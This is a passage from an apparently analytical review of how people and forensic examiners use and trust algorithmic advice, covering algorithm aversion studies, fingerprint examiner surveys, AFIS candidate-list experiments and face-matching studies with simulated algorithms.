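In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same, nearly perfect advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. On average, participants moved their estimates 45 percent of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked researchers in the field to predict the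 result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because the participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues checked this by reusing the airline task without the practice rounds. Of the participants who chose between the algorithm and another person, 88 percent chose the algorithm. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 percent did. This suggests that people often favour an algorithm before they have any experience of it.

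In the last experiment, Logg and colleagues put four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. One used the photograph, and the others were about the probability of events such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The lay participants again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the lay participants were more accurate with advice from an algorithm.

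The finding about accuracy is shaky because it rests on only three events. One was sanctions in response to a cyber attack. The advice gave this a 12 percent chance and it happened, so anyone with a higher estimate was more accurate if they ignored the advice. The professionals and the lay group also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were older on average.

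The finding about advice is more useful for a forensic laboratory. If examiners resemble these professionals, they discount all outside opinions, not only advice from software, and getting used to the software may not change that. The experiment also resembles Level 1, where examiners are most free to discount advice, so Level 1 may be a poor test of how much an algorithm could help.

A more recent comparison comes from medicine and involves a task closer to fingerprint work. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 doctors, four of them experts, who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. The doctors judged the videos with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions and let readers calculate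 how often the experts and the other doctors changed their answers when the AI was available.

| Situation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong without it: doctor corrected the answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| AI right, doctor right without it: doctor changed to a wrong answer | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right without it: doctor changed to a wrong answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

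Roser and colleagues emphasise that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer despite correct advice, and suggest algorithm aversion as a possible explanation. But this comparison is based on only five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. The top row of the table is better evidence of resistance, though the numbers are still small. With the AI, the experts' accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent and the non-experts' from 68 to 75 percent, so the non-experts caught up. Experts were not visibly less likely than non-experts to make a mistake by following the AI.

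The AI alone was right in 85 percent of these decisions, well above the rate for either group. Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly trusting the AI would have produced correct answers in about 16 percent more cases. That figure includes only the mistakes doctors made when the AI's advice was correct. Doctors who blindly trusted the AI would also have made the wrong decision in 55 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong, which reduces the net gain to about 11 percent.

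The doctors' opinions of the system did not match their use of it. The experts rated it as easier to use than the non-experts did, yet they corrected fewer of their own mistakes with its help. When asked why they had disregarded it, doctors often couldn't give a specific reason and said it "did not feel right". Of the 16 who answered a survey, 14 recommended AI for inexperienced examiners, but only 9 for specialists in the condition.

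### What forensic practitioners say

The largest survey of fingerprint examiners on a related question concerns the wording of reports. For *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, Swofford, Cole and King (2021) invited about 1,700 members of the International Association for Identification, the main professional body for fingerprint examiners, to take part in August and September 2018. They received 301 usable responses (17.7 percent). The title comes from one respondent's description of probabilistic reporting.

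A categorical report states that two prints come from the same source, while a probabilistic report explicitly allows for some probability that they do not. The survey asked examiners which kind they wrote, and 247 supplied samples of their wording. Swofford and colleagues classed 98 percent of these samples as categorical. Thirty examiners believed they already reported probabilistically, but only four of them did.

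The survey also asked whether a shift towards probabilistic language was appropriate. Of 265 examiners who reported categorically, 58 percent thought it was not, 32 percent thought it was and 10 percent were neutral. Swofford and colleagues summarise this as two-thirds opposed, which leaves out the neutral answers. Respondents also said whether they agreed with each objection on a list.

| Objection | Share agreeing |
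|---|---|
| Defence attorneys would exploit the language to create reasonable doubt | 79% |
| Judges or jurors would not understand it | 79% |
| Investigators would not know how to interpret it | 69% |
| A probabilistic conclusion is too weak | 48% |
| I do not understand probabilities well enough to testify | 44% |
| Wrong associations would increase significantly | 28% |
| My professional certification would be in jeopardy | 15% |

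The concern about certification has a historical basis, because from 1979 to 2010 the association officially opposed testimony about "possible, probable, or likely" identifications, and members who gave it risked losing their certification.

This survey is indirect evidence about algorithms, because examiners can write probabilistic reports without software, and laboratories can run software as a check without changing their reports. It is still relevant to tools such as FRStat, which produce a ratio that somebody may have to explain in court. Examiners were worried about lawyers and jurors, and nearly half doubted their own grasp of probability. These were the most common objections, and they have little to do with disappointment at seeing a machine fail.

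Gradual adoption would ease some of these worries more than others. Training in statistics should help the 44 percent who didn't feel able to testify. A pilot at Level 1 would do much less for worries about the courtroom, because the output stays out of the reported conclusion and examiners get little practice defending it. They could be comfortable with the software by the time they reach Level 2 or 3 but still dread cross-examination.

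Some opponents also objected on scientific grounds. When the 154 opponents explained their views in their own words, 36 mentioned confusing the jury and 26 said that probability was not ready for use, typically because they thought no adequate statistical model existed. Six objected that the models do not capture all the information in a print. An examiner who doubts the science needs validation results for the model, which months of using it cannot adequately replace.

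Laboratory managers sounded more favourable to algorithms. Three of the 15 people Swofford and Champod interviewed between September and November 2021 directed laboratories in large American cities. All three favoured algorithms as a supplement to an examiner's judgment but opposed using them as a replacement. One expected an algorithm to help a laboratory with too few analysts keep up with its caseload. Two would rely mainly on validation to decide whether to trust a tool, and saw demands for its source code as a courtroom tactic. The third thought validation was important but could not fully replace understanding how the tool worked.

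These managers also feared trusting algorithms too much. One thought the biggest risk was becoming "overly reliant" and replacing an overconfident expert with a supposedly infallible algorithm. Swofford, who conducted the interviews, had helped to develop FRStat, which may have made the managers more willing to praise algorithms.

Two more recent pieces by practitioners present arguments without data on their colleagues' attitudes. In *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025), a fingerprint examiner with 15 years of casework imagines a burglary in which the only trace is a partial print, and compares a conventional database search with a hypothetical AI system that predicts characteristics such as the person's sex and height. The examiner concludes that AI should augment expert judgment and that experts will have to check its output and explain it to courts. In *Why Forensic Science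 Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Niki Osborne, who works at a forensic institute in New Zealand, argues that keeping humans in the loop is not enough.

A newer and much bigger survey is less relevant than its size suggests. Cellebrite's *2025 Industry Trends Survey* covered more than 2,000 law enforcement professionals in 97 countries. According to Police1, a police news site, over half had a positive view of AI and 61 percent considered it a valuable asset in digital forensics and investigations. But Cellebrite sells digital investigation tools, and its respondents included police chiefs and prosecutors as well as examiners. Approving of AI for searching a suspect's phone is also very different from letting a comparison model overrule one's opinion of a fingerprint.

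### Acceptance and accuracy

The experiments offer reasonable support for introducing algorithms gradually to gain people's acceptance. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they keep some control, and professionals who are confident in their own judgment will probably resent losing that control suddenly. But the evidence is incomplete, because none of the experiments compared gradual and sudden introduction or followed professionals through months of use.

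Whether examiners should accept a particular algorithm is a separate question. Dietvorst and colleagues could treat reluctance as an error because their model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Suppose instead that a tool misjudges 10 of every 100 smudged prints and examiners misjudge only 5. Letting examiners adjust the output slightly might make them just as willing to use the tool, and the laboratory's results would get worse as they relied on it more.

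Some ways of winning acceptance would even damage calibration. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. A laboratory that wanted enthusiastic examiners could therefore hide the tool's failures and soon satisfy a rule that requires only experience and established trust. If a laboratory instead showed its examiners every known error, they might trust the tool less after a year than at the start. The rule would then keep that laboratory at a low level of automation even if the tool was more accurate than the examiners.

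DNA analysis suggests that people can have a better reason to accept an algorithm than familiarity with it. Analysts use probabilistic genotyping software to calculate likelihood ratios from DNA samples. *From understanding to justifying* describes this software as widely accepted after heavy discussion, partly because statisticians understand precisely what every parameter in the model represents. People would still need test results to know how often the software goes wrong.

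## How do fingerprint examiners respond to automated tools?

Surveys record what examiners think of algorithms, but a few researchers have run experiments that changed what working fingerprint examiners saw while they compared prints. In one set of experiments, they altered candidate lists from an AFIS, a tool examiners already knew well. In another, they supplied quality measures and likelihood ratios, which were new to most of the profession. Examiners sometimes changed how they worked without changing what they reported, so a tool's apparent effect can depend on which of the two a researcher measured.

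### How a search changes the examiner's task

Dror and Mnookin (2010), in *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, distinguished three degrees to which technology takes over parts of an expert's thinking. Dror and Wertheim (2011) summarise them in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*. A machine may only save time, as a calculator does. It may work alongside the expert, with each contributing something the other can't, as when a doctor interprets an X-ray. Or it may make the judgment that matters and leave the expert a secondary role, roughly like that of someone who operates a breath test for alcohol.

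An AFIS search seems to fit the middle description. No examiner could look through millions of prints, and the software only suggests candidates. Dror and Mnookin thought that AFIS also changes the examiner's own part of the work. Before AFIS, examiners mostly compared a trace with the prints of people the police already suspected, and a close resemblance by chance was unlikely. Searching a huge database makes look-alikes more likely, so examiners should require more agreement before they report an identification. Yet Dror and Wertheim found no guidance on this from professional bodies or from the dozens of laboratories they looked at. They mention the FBI's mistake after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when a search turned up a remarkably similar print from the wrong man.

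The list also ranks the candidates and shows a score beside each one. People tend to prefer the first option they see even when the order is random, and examiners have more reason to do so because they expect a ranked list to put the likeliest matches at the top. They may look less carefully at the candidates further down.

### Altered candidate lists

To find out, Dror and Wertheim sent altered lists to 23 qualified examiners as part of the examiners' normal work. The examiners didn't know they were in a study, which is a great strength of the design because people who know researchers are testing them for bias may take more care than usual.

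The researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, because clear prints leave less room for outside influence. For each print, a NIST algorithm searched the fingerprints of just over 3,000 people and listed 10 or 20 candidates. The researchers put the true match into about half the lists they sent out, placing it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received the same latent print with the match in different places, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the print. Each examiner had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which made 2,400 comparisons per person and 55,200 in all.

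Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top than when it appeared anywhere else. The difference for the last position was probably larger than recorded, because the time recorded there also included the button presses that closed the batch.

But examiners missed the match about equally often wherever it was in the list. They missed 26 percent of matches at the top, 28 percent near the top, 31 percent near the bottom and 26 percent in last place, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Overall they missed 502 of 1,832 matches, either by excluding the right person or by calling the comparison inconclusive.

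Dror and Wertheim still conclude that position contributed to misses, though indirectly. Quick comparisons ended in a miss more often than slow ones, and position made the most difference when examiners were quick. If time was measured in seconds, their regression coefficients imply that an examiner who spent 30 seconds on the match would miss it about 39 percent of the time if it was at the top and 49 percent if it was lower down. At a little over two minutes, both rates are 29 percent. In still slower comparisons, examiners miss the match slightly more often when it is at the top, which helps explain why position made no difference overall.

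This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't control how long examiners spent on each print, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether haste caused the misses. Examiners usually spent longer on the top candidate, so those who dealt with it in 30 seconds may have been unusually fast or had an unusually easy print. Comparing them with examiners who spent 30 seconds on a lower candidate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of position. The abstract of the journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), reports that position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives but omits these complications.

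False identifications were rare (49 in the whole experiment) and clustered on the first two candidates. In the lists of 10, each step down the list cut the odds of a false identification by about a third. Some of the 49 may have been misclicks, because the examiner had marked two or more people on one list as the source of the same print. After Dror and Wertheim removed these cases, the remaining 12 errors still clustered near the top.

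An AFIS lists the most similar prints first, though, so the top candidates are also the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the false identifications occurred on lists where the true match appeared further down. This happened four times in the lists of 20. They conclude that position, not similarity, misled the examiners. I don't think the data they give show this, because an examiner could be fooled by the most similar wrong print and also fail to recognise a smudged true match, regardless of the order of the list.

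Two more experiments used the same design with new prints. One changed the scores and shuffled some of the lists, and the other made the same changes and also varied the position of the match.

| What the researchers changed | Matches missed | False identifications | Overall effect on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the match | 502 of 1,832 (27%) | 49 | None from position |
| Order and scores | 304 of 1,224 (25%) | 31 | More misses in shuffled lists; none from the scores |
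| Position, order and scores | 285 of 1,832 (16%) | 22 | None from position, order or scores |

In the last experiment, the position of the match had no detectable effect on how long examiners spent on it, so the clearest result of the first experiment did not recur. Examiners did spend longer on matches with higher scores, although the report's abstract describes them as unaffected by scores. The most consistent finding was that false identifications clustered near the top, as they did again in the experiment with altered scores.

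Even where examiners favoured the top candidate, they weren't necessarily relying too much on the AFIS. A good system usually ranks a true match first, so it makes sense to look hardest at the top of the list. In the first experiment, however, the match was at the top of only about a quarter of the lists that contained it, and nobody had told the examiners that their casework habits no longer suited these lists. It is therefore rather reassuring that they found the match about as often in last place as in first.

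Laboratory rules could make the effect of list position worse. These examiners had to compare every candidate, but some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they have made an identification. In those jurisdictions, a false identification near the top of the list would end the search before the examiner reached the right person.

### Shuffled lists and hidden scores

An obvious countermeasure is to present the candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim note that this would be a simple software change, but they don't recommend it without evidence that examiners would do better.

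The National Police of the Netherlands has considered shuffling the candidate list and removing the scores, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). Riemen manages the force's national system. The concern is that if 95 percent of hits are in first place, examiners will pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them.

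The Dutch system already includes other safeguards. Examiners don't see candidates' names, and they see a candidate's print only after they have analysed the latent one. When an examiner reports a hit, two others compare the prints independently. When a search produces no hit, the examiner adjusts the marked features and runs it again. If there is still no hit, a third examiner repeats the process. This last safeguard seems to protect against missed matches more directly than shuffling does, because another examiner may notice what a colleague overlooked.

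If a list of 20 candidates were shuffled, an examiner would have to check 10.5 of them on average to reach the match, instead of usually finding it first. Removing the scores would also hide the gap between the top two scores, which is the FBI Laboratory's best indicator that the top candidate is correct.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is the shuffled lists in Dror and Wertheim's later experiments, and the results aren't encouraging. In one experiment, shuffling raised the odds of a missed match by nearly half, and in the lists of 10 it also made false identifications more likely. In the other, it had no detectable effect on misses. However, the examiners had no reason to doubt the order, and the scores they saw no longer belonged to the prints beside them. Examiners who knew the order was random and saw no scores might spread their attention more evenly. These results support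 Gibb and Riemen's view that the idea needs more research.

A laboratory might instead hide the ranks and scores until the examiner has recorded a conclusion on every candidate, then reveal them as a check. In Swofford and Champod's Levels 1 and 2, the examiner also reaches a conclusion before seeing the algorithm's result. Examiners would no longer save time by starting with the most likely candidate, but they would re-examine a high-ranking print that they had excluded.

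### Quality maps and likelihood ratios

Langenburg, Champod and Genessay (2012), in *Informing the judgments of fingerprint analysts using quality metric and statistical assessment tools*, studied how analysts would use information from much less familiar tools. They checked the analysts' conclusions against the true source of each print. Langenburg's presentation slides, *Issues of Bias and Statistics*, list what each of the six groups received.

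| Group | Information supplied with the prints |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A map of the minutiae that a group of experts agreed on |
| 3 | A likelihood ratio for the strength of the match |
| 4 | A map of how clear the ridge detail was |
| 5 | A chart of the conclusions that experts had reached |
| 6 | The clarity map and the likelihood ratio |

Information from other experts had the most effect. Analysts who received it chose minutiae more consistently and accurately. Their conclusions were also more accurate, though the improvement in error rates was slight, according to the slides, and Langenburg cautions that the data do not clearly link better marking to better conclusions. The clarity map also affected which minutiae analysts chose but had little influence on the conclusions they reported. The likelihood ratio did not appear to influence their reported conclusions.

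Better marking still matters because a statistical tool that works from an examiner's marks can only be as consistent as those marks. Langenburg gives the example of two analysts who each marked 11 minutiae on the same print. Some of the points they marked were different, even though their equal counts made them appear to agree completely.

Swofford and Champod later cited this experiment as evidence that practitioners given algorithms "tended to disregard them in favor of their own judgments". Champod was an author of both papers, but the description is too broad. It fits the likelihood ratio better than the clarity map, which changed how analysts marked prints. Analysts also made good use of the other experts' views, so they did not simply prefer their own judgment.

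Even for the likelihood ratio, "disregard" is a stronger claim than the result supports. Suppose the ratio agrees with an examiner's opinion on 90 of 100 pairs of prints. Only the other 10 can show whether the examiner follows it. If the examiner defers to the ratio on half of those, only 5 of the 100 conclusions will change, and a small experiment might not detect the difference.

There is some reason to expect examiners to agree with automated tools. Neumann, Champod and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Understanding and the Reliability of the Concept of "Sufficiency"*, recorded the features that 146 examiners and trainees marked on 15 pairs of prints, then used machine-learning models to find which factors best accounted for the participants' decisions. The number and arrangement of the minutiae mattered most. A ratio based on the same minutiae would therefore often reflect information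 that examiners had already considered.

Some analysts' comments also show that they took the ratio seriously. One had reached a conclusion before looking at the ratio but still wanted to check it, and wrote, "I almost feel as if I am biased by the LR's conclusion." Another thought the ratio made examiners second-guess themselves and spend extra time rechecking their work. A third, however, reported that it had no influence on a decision that turned out to be wrong.

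For one pair of similar prints from different fingers, the likelihood ratio (LR) apparently favoured a common source. An analyst inclined to exclude the match wrote that "your LR likes it, so it has caused me to be uncertain". Another saw that the ratio supported an identification but still thought the prints didn't match. The second analyst was right to set the statistic aside, and a laboratory that treated that decision as resistance to the tool would be training its examiners to make false identifications.

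Another comment complicates a rule based on experience. An analyst wrote of "starting to understand how to really utilize the quality map" on a trial where they had just made a false identification. This is only one remark, but it shows that someone can feel more comfortable with a tool without knowing that their latest answer was wrong.

### Does familiarity explain the difference?

Familiarity may explain why examiners rely on an AFIS but discount likelihood ratios. Cole and Sola date commercial AFIS products to the mid-1980s, whereas examiners had few opportunities to use a statistical model. Britain's Forensic Science Service began developing one in the 1990s and was marketing it by the early 2000s, but the organisation closed and the product disappeared. Its developers later published the mathematics without any software. Researchers in Lausanne gave their own model away, but it required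 considerable computer skill, and only the academics who had built it offered technical support. Many examiners therefore never had the chance to become familiar with such a tool, whatever they thought of statistics.

Familiarity does not explain all the results, however. Ranks and scores appear on the same AFIS screen, so examiners should be familiar with both, yet Dror and Wertheim judged that the ranks had the stronger influence. The clarity map was new, but it still changed how analysts marked prints. If familiarity were the main cause, the scores should have had more effect and the map less.

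The kind of help a tool offers may matter more. A rank affects where an examiner looks first and perhaps for how long, and it can do so even if the examiner never consciously decides to trust the machine. A clarity map points to particular ridges that the examiner can inspect. A likelihood ratio is a single number for the whole comparison, and the examiner has to decide what to do if it conflicts with what they see. The number alone doesn't show the reasons behind it, and one of Langenburg's analysts refused to be influenced by others "unless they can show me why".

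The experiments also measured different things under different conditions. Dror and Wertheim timed people who thought they were doing casework. Langenburg and colleagues looked at conclusions and marked features, and at least some of their analysts knew they were in a study, as their comments to the researchers show. Much of the contrast disappears if we compare only the reported conclusions. The position of the match had no overall effect on how often examiners missed it, and the likelihood ratio had no apparent effect on what they reported. The main exception is that false identifications clustered at the top of the list, which similarity between the prints may partly explain.

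Length of service is a poor measure of how familiar examiners are with statistical tools. Neumann and colleagues found that training, certification and years of experience played no major role in examiners' decisions. But that experience was in comparing fingerprints, and an examiner with 20 years of it might still be new to statistical tools.

A better test would give the same likelihood ratios, some of them misleading, to examiners who had used the tool for a year and to examiners who had just finished training on it. Both groups would see the ratios at the same point in the comparison. If the experienced examiners followed the sound ratios more often than the new ones did, but the misleading ratios no more often, experience would have improved their calibration. If they followed both more often, experience would only have made them more trusting.

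## Does trusting a face-matching algorithm make people more accurate?

Experiments on face matching come closer to such a test than the fingerprint studies do. Participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a traveller's passport. People find this easy with faces they know, but with strangers they typically get 10 to 30 percent of pairs wrong. Researchers know the right answer for every pair and can plant errors in an algorithm's output to see who catches them. Some have also asked participants how much they trust the algorithm, which lets them compare trust and accuracy in the same people.

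A facial recognition algorithm converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers that describes the face. It calculates how similar the lists are and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. In most of the experiments, participants see only the answer, "same" or "different".

### Trust and improvement

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 Americans recruited online. Participants first judged 40 pairs of faces without help, half of which showed the same person. The researchers then showed them three examples of a simulated algorithm's answers, one of them wrong, and told them it would be right 95 percent of the time. Before using the algorithm, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted it and how confident they were in their own ability. They then judged 40 new pairs with the algorithm's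 answer on the screen and got no feedback.

The main measure of trust compares the two ratings:

relative trust = trust in the algorithm − confidence in oneself

Someone who rates the algorithm 8 and themselves 6 has a relative trust of 2. A negative score means they trust themselves more than the algorithm. The average score was about 1.6.

Accuracy rose from 82.2 percent without the algorithm to 91.3 percent with it. Because people who start well have less room to improve, Carragher and colleagues measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

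improvement = (correct with help − correct without help) / errors without help

Improvement here is the gain in right answers divided by the number of answers a person initially got wrong. Going from 26 right answers out of 40 to 33 is therefore a 50 percent improvement (7/14), as is going from 36 to 38 (2/4). Relative trust correlated moderately with improvement (0.32), leaving most of the variation between people unexplained.

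Simpler questions gave similar results. When asked directly, 130 participants said they trusted the algorithm to help them and 30 said they didn't. The median gain in accuracy was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who didn't. Participants who expected the algorithm to do better than they would achieved a median of 60 percent of their possible improvement, compared with 22 percent for the 25 who expected to do better than the algorithm.

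Those 25 had little basis for their confidence, since they had done no better than the others without help. Across the whole sample, self-confidence after the unaided round was almost unrelated to accuracy in that round (a correlation of 0.09). Low relative trust was therefore a poor indicator of who could do without the algorithm.

Trusting participants also did worse when the algorithm was wrong, which it was on two of the 40 pairs in the assisted round. They got an average of 1.06 of these two pairs right, compared with 1.33 for distrusting participants. Both groups had averaged about 1.55 when they judged such pairs without seeing the wrong answer. The wrong answers therefore lowered the trusting group's score by about half a correct decision per person, about twice the drop in the distrusting group. This comparison is shaky because it rests on two pairs per person and only 30 distrusting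 participants, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

Trusting the algorithm was still worthwhile overall because it was right on the other 38 pairs. A gain of 10 percentage points means four more correct answers out of 40, and a gain of 6.25 points means 2.5 more. But everyone used the same accurate algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether the trusting participants had recognized its accuracy or would have trusted an inaccurate one just as much. The researchers also measured trust instead of assigning it, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result.

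The researchers at least asked about trust before participants used the algorithm. In an earlier sample of 101 people, they asked only at the end whether participants would choose a computer's help or a person's next time. Those who chose the computer had gained 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 for those who chose a person, but a good experience could have produced the preference for the computer.

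Attitudes changed with use in the main experiment. Of the 30 participants who hadn't trusted the algorithm to help, 14 said afterwards that it had helped. Only 6 of the 130 who had trusted it said it hadn't helped. Average trust rose from 7.46 to 7.78 and self-confidence from 5.90 to 6.26, so relative trust hardly changed. Both rose even though participants hadn't learned how often they or the algorithm were right. The session was far too short to show what months of use would do.

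### Why the pair can do worse than the algorithm

Participants improved by nine percentage points but still did worse than the algorithm, which would have scored 95 percent alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found the same shortfall in a series of earlier experiments. The shortfall appeared even when the algorithm erred only on the pairs people found easiest, which more than 89 percent of people got right without help. Participants often failed to correct these errors and also overruled many of the algorithm's correct answers.

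Some arithmetic shows how a person can gain from an algorithm while the pair loses. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the person overturns. Then:

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

A person using the algorithm does better than the algorithm alone only if they correct more errors than they create. In the 2024 experiment, the published averages imply that participants corrected about 1.1 of the algorithm's 2 errors and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 right answers. This left 36.5 right answers out of 40, compared with 38 for the algorithm alone and about 33 for the participants alone.

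This condition becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. If a person catches half the errors of a 95 percent accurate algorithm, the pair becomes less accurate than the algorithm alone once the person overturns more than one in 38 of its right answers. If the algorithm is 99.9 percent accurate, as the best ones are on good photographs, the limit is about one in 2,000. A skilled examiner with a slight tendency to second-guess the algorithm would quickly exceed that.

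Participants seem to have partly expected to do badly. They knew the algorithm was right 95 percent of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5 percent with its help. Only 12 of the 160 thought they would do better than the algorithm.

Some participants scored higher than the algorithm's 95 percent. With its help, 22 scored 97.5 percent and 15 scored 100 percent, while 37 scored exactly 95 percent. Of those 37, eight had accepted every answer, and another eight had caught both of the algorithm's errors but overturned two correct answers. A laboratory that recorded only total accuracy could not tell these two groups apart.

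Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best results come from people who are already good at matching faces and also trust the algorithm. But the 15 people who got perfect scores with the algorithm's help had averaged 86.2 percent without it, only four points above the whole sample. They had just two algorithm errors to catch, so some of the perfect scores may have been due to luck, and a second round would have shown whether they could repeat them. Skill did not guarantee a perfect score either, since the three people who had scored 100 percent unaided made one, two and three mistakes with help, though on different faces.

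### How an answer shifts a judgment

An algorithm's answer could distract people from the faces or change how much resemblance they require before they call two faces the same. Psychologists measure the first effect as a change in *sensitivity*, which is how well someone distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the second as a change in *criterion*, which is the amount of resemblance they require. A person with a looser criterion accepts more true matches and more false ones.

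In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label beside each pair showing an earlier decision, "same person" or "different people", supposedly made by a computer or another human. For each pair, half of those who saw labels got one label and half got the opposite one, so overall the labels carried no information about whether the faces matched.

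The labels still influenced people. Volunteers accepted 25 percent of the non-matching pairs as the same person when the label was "same", and 17 percent when it was "different". For true matches, the figures were 72 and 66 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the labels helped about as often as they hurt. The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion for calling two faces the same person, but sensitivity stayed about the same, so the volunteers were still looking at the faces. The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step on the seven-point response scale. The paper describes the shift as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", which is true around the middle of the scale.

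Labels from humans and computers had almost exactly the same effect, even though distrust of humans was more common. Among those asked about other humans, 18 percent did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers. Howard and colleagues compared groups, so individuals who distrusted a source may still have resisted its labels somewhat more.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) was a follow-up in which some of the 150 participants saw pairs with a digitally added mask on one face. The criterion under "same" and "different" labels differed by 0.21 without the mask, close to the earlier result, and by 0.45 with it. Accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent with the mask, but participants were just as confident as those who had seen whole faces.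 With less of the face visible, they relied more on the algorithm, apparently without noticing.

A second study suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell people how often the algorithm is right. Its 334 participants all saw masked faces and labels, and were told that the algorithm was right either 65 or 95 percent of the time. The gap in the criterion was 0.16 among those told 65 percent and 0.25 among those told 95 percent. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.45 in the first study, but only the 0.16 gap differed significantly from it, and the comparison is between separate studies. The stated rate seems to remind people that the algorithm makes mistakes.

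The labels were right only half the time, so both stated accuracy rates were false. Before the task, 69 percent of participants with labels said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, this fell to 53 percent among those told "95 percent" and 45 percent among those told "65 percent". Participants received no feedback, so they must have compared the labels with their own impressions. Here, that comparison rightly lowered their trust, but it would mislead people who are poor at matching faces if they were judging a good algorithm.

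### Rare mismatches and similarity scores

These tests contain as many mismatches as matches, but passport officers see very few impostors, and people are more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used 160 pairs, only 16 of them mismatches, and chose faces to reflect the ethnic mix of London. They used a real algorithm with no added errors, which got every pair right. Participants knew that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests.

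Participants rated each pair of faces without help, then rated it again after seeing the algorithm's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by similar amounts, but nobody reached perfect accuracy. The algorithm made no errors, so anyone could have scored 100 percent by copying it. This makes the experiment an unusually clear measure of under-reliance, because every disagreement with the algorithm was a mistake.

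The score helped people judge when to rely on the algorithm. Those who saw it changed their ratings more for pairs far from the threshold than for pairs close to it. Those who saw only the answer changed their ratings by about the same amount regardless of how far the pair was from the threshold. They were also more willing to call a pair a match, even in their first ratings, before they had seen the output for that pair. A laboratory can keep the output for a pair from influencing an examiner's opinion of it by requiring the opinion first, but a long run of matches may still affect how the examiner approaches the next pair.

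Mueller and colleagues conclude that the bare answer biased people towards "match". But in their third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without any algorithm, and their criterion was not significantly different from that of the group who saw bare answers. The group who saw scores was less inclined than either of these groups to call a pair a match. The scores may have reduced a bias that people already had, rather than the bare answers creating one.

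The study also asked the group with bare answers ten questions about their trust in AI. Their scores showed almost no correlation with accuracy when using the algorithm (−0.08) or with improvement (−0.04). This is consistent with the finding about relative trust, which compared trust in one algorithm with the person's confidence in their own skill at the same task. Fifty-six people are too few to rule out a weak link, but a laboratory trying to predict how examiners will use a tool would do better to ask about that tool than about AI in general.

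Showing scores beside a list of suspects can bias how people judge the faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people acting as forensic examiners compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The candidates were given "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, regardless of how their faces looked. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the top score as most similar to the robber (4.21, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others).

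The scores did not affect whom participants identified. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8 percent the one scored 90 and 33.6 percent the one scored 84. Like the clarity maps in the fingerprint experiment, the scores changed an intermediate judgment, in this case the similarity rating, but not the reported conclusion. Even that effect is uncertain. The first candidate always had the score of 98 and the last always had 84, so participants may have rated the first face higher because of its position.

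In a second task, a candidate's supposed criminal record had a clearer effect. Participants who identified someone chose the man with similar past convictions 51 percent of the time, about twice as often as either of the other candidates. The faces were all white in one task and all black in the other, so the results don't show that a criminal record influences people more than a score does. More worryingly, about three-quarters of participants in the first task identified an innocent man, whatever his score.

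### Hard faces, little time and bad algorithms

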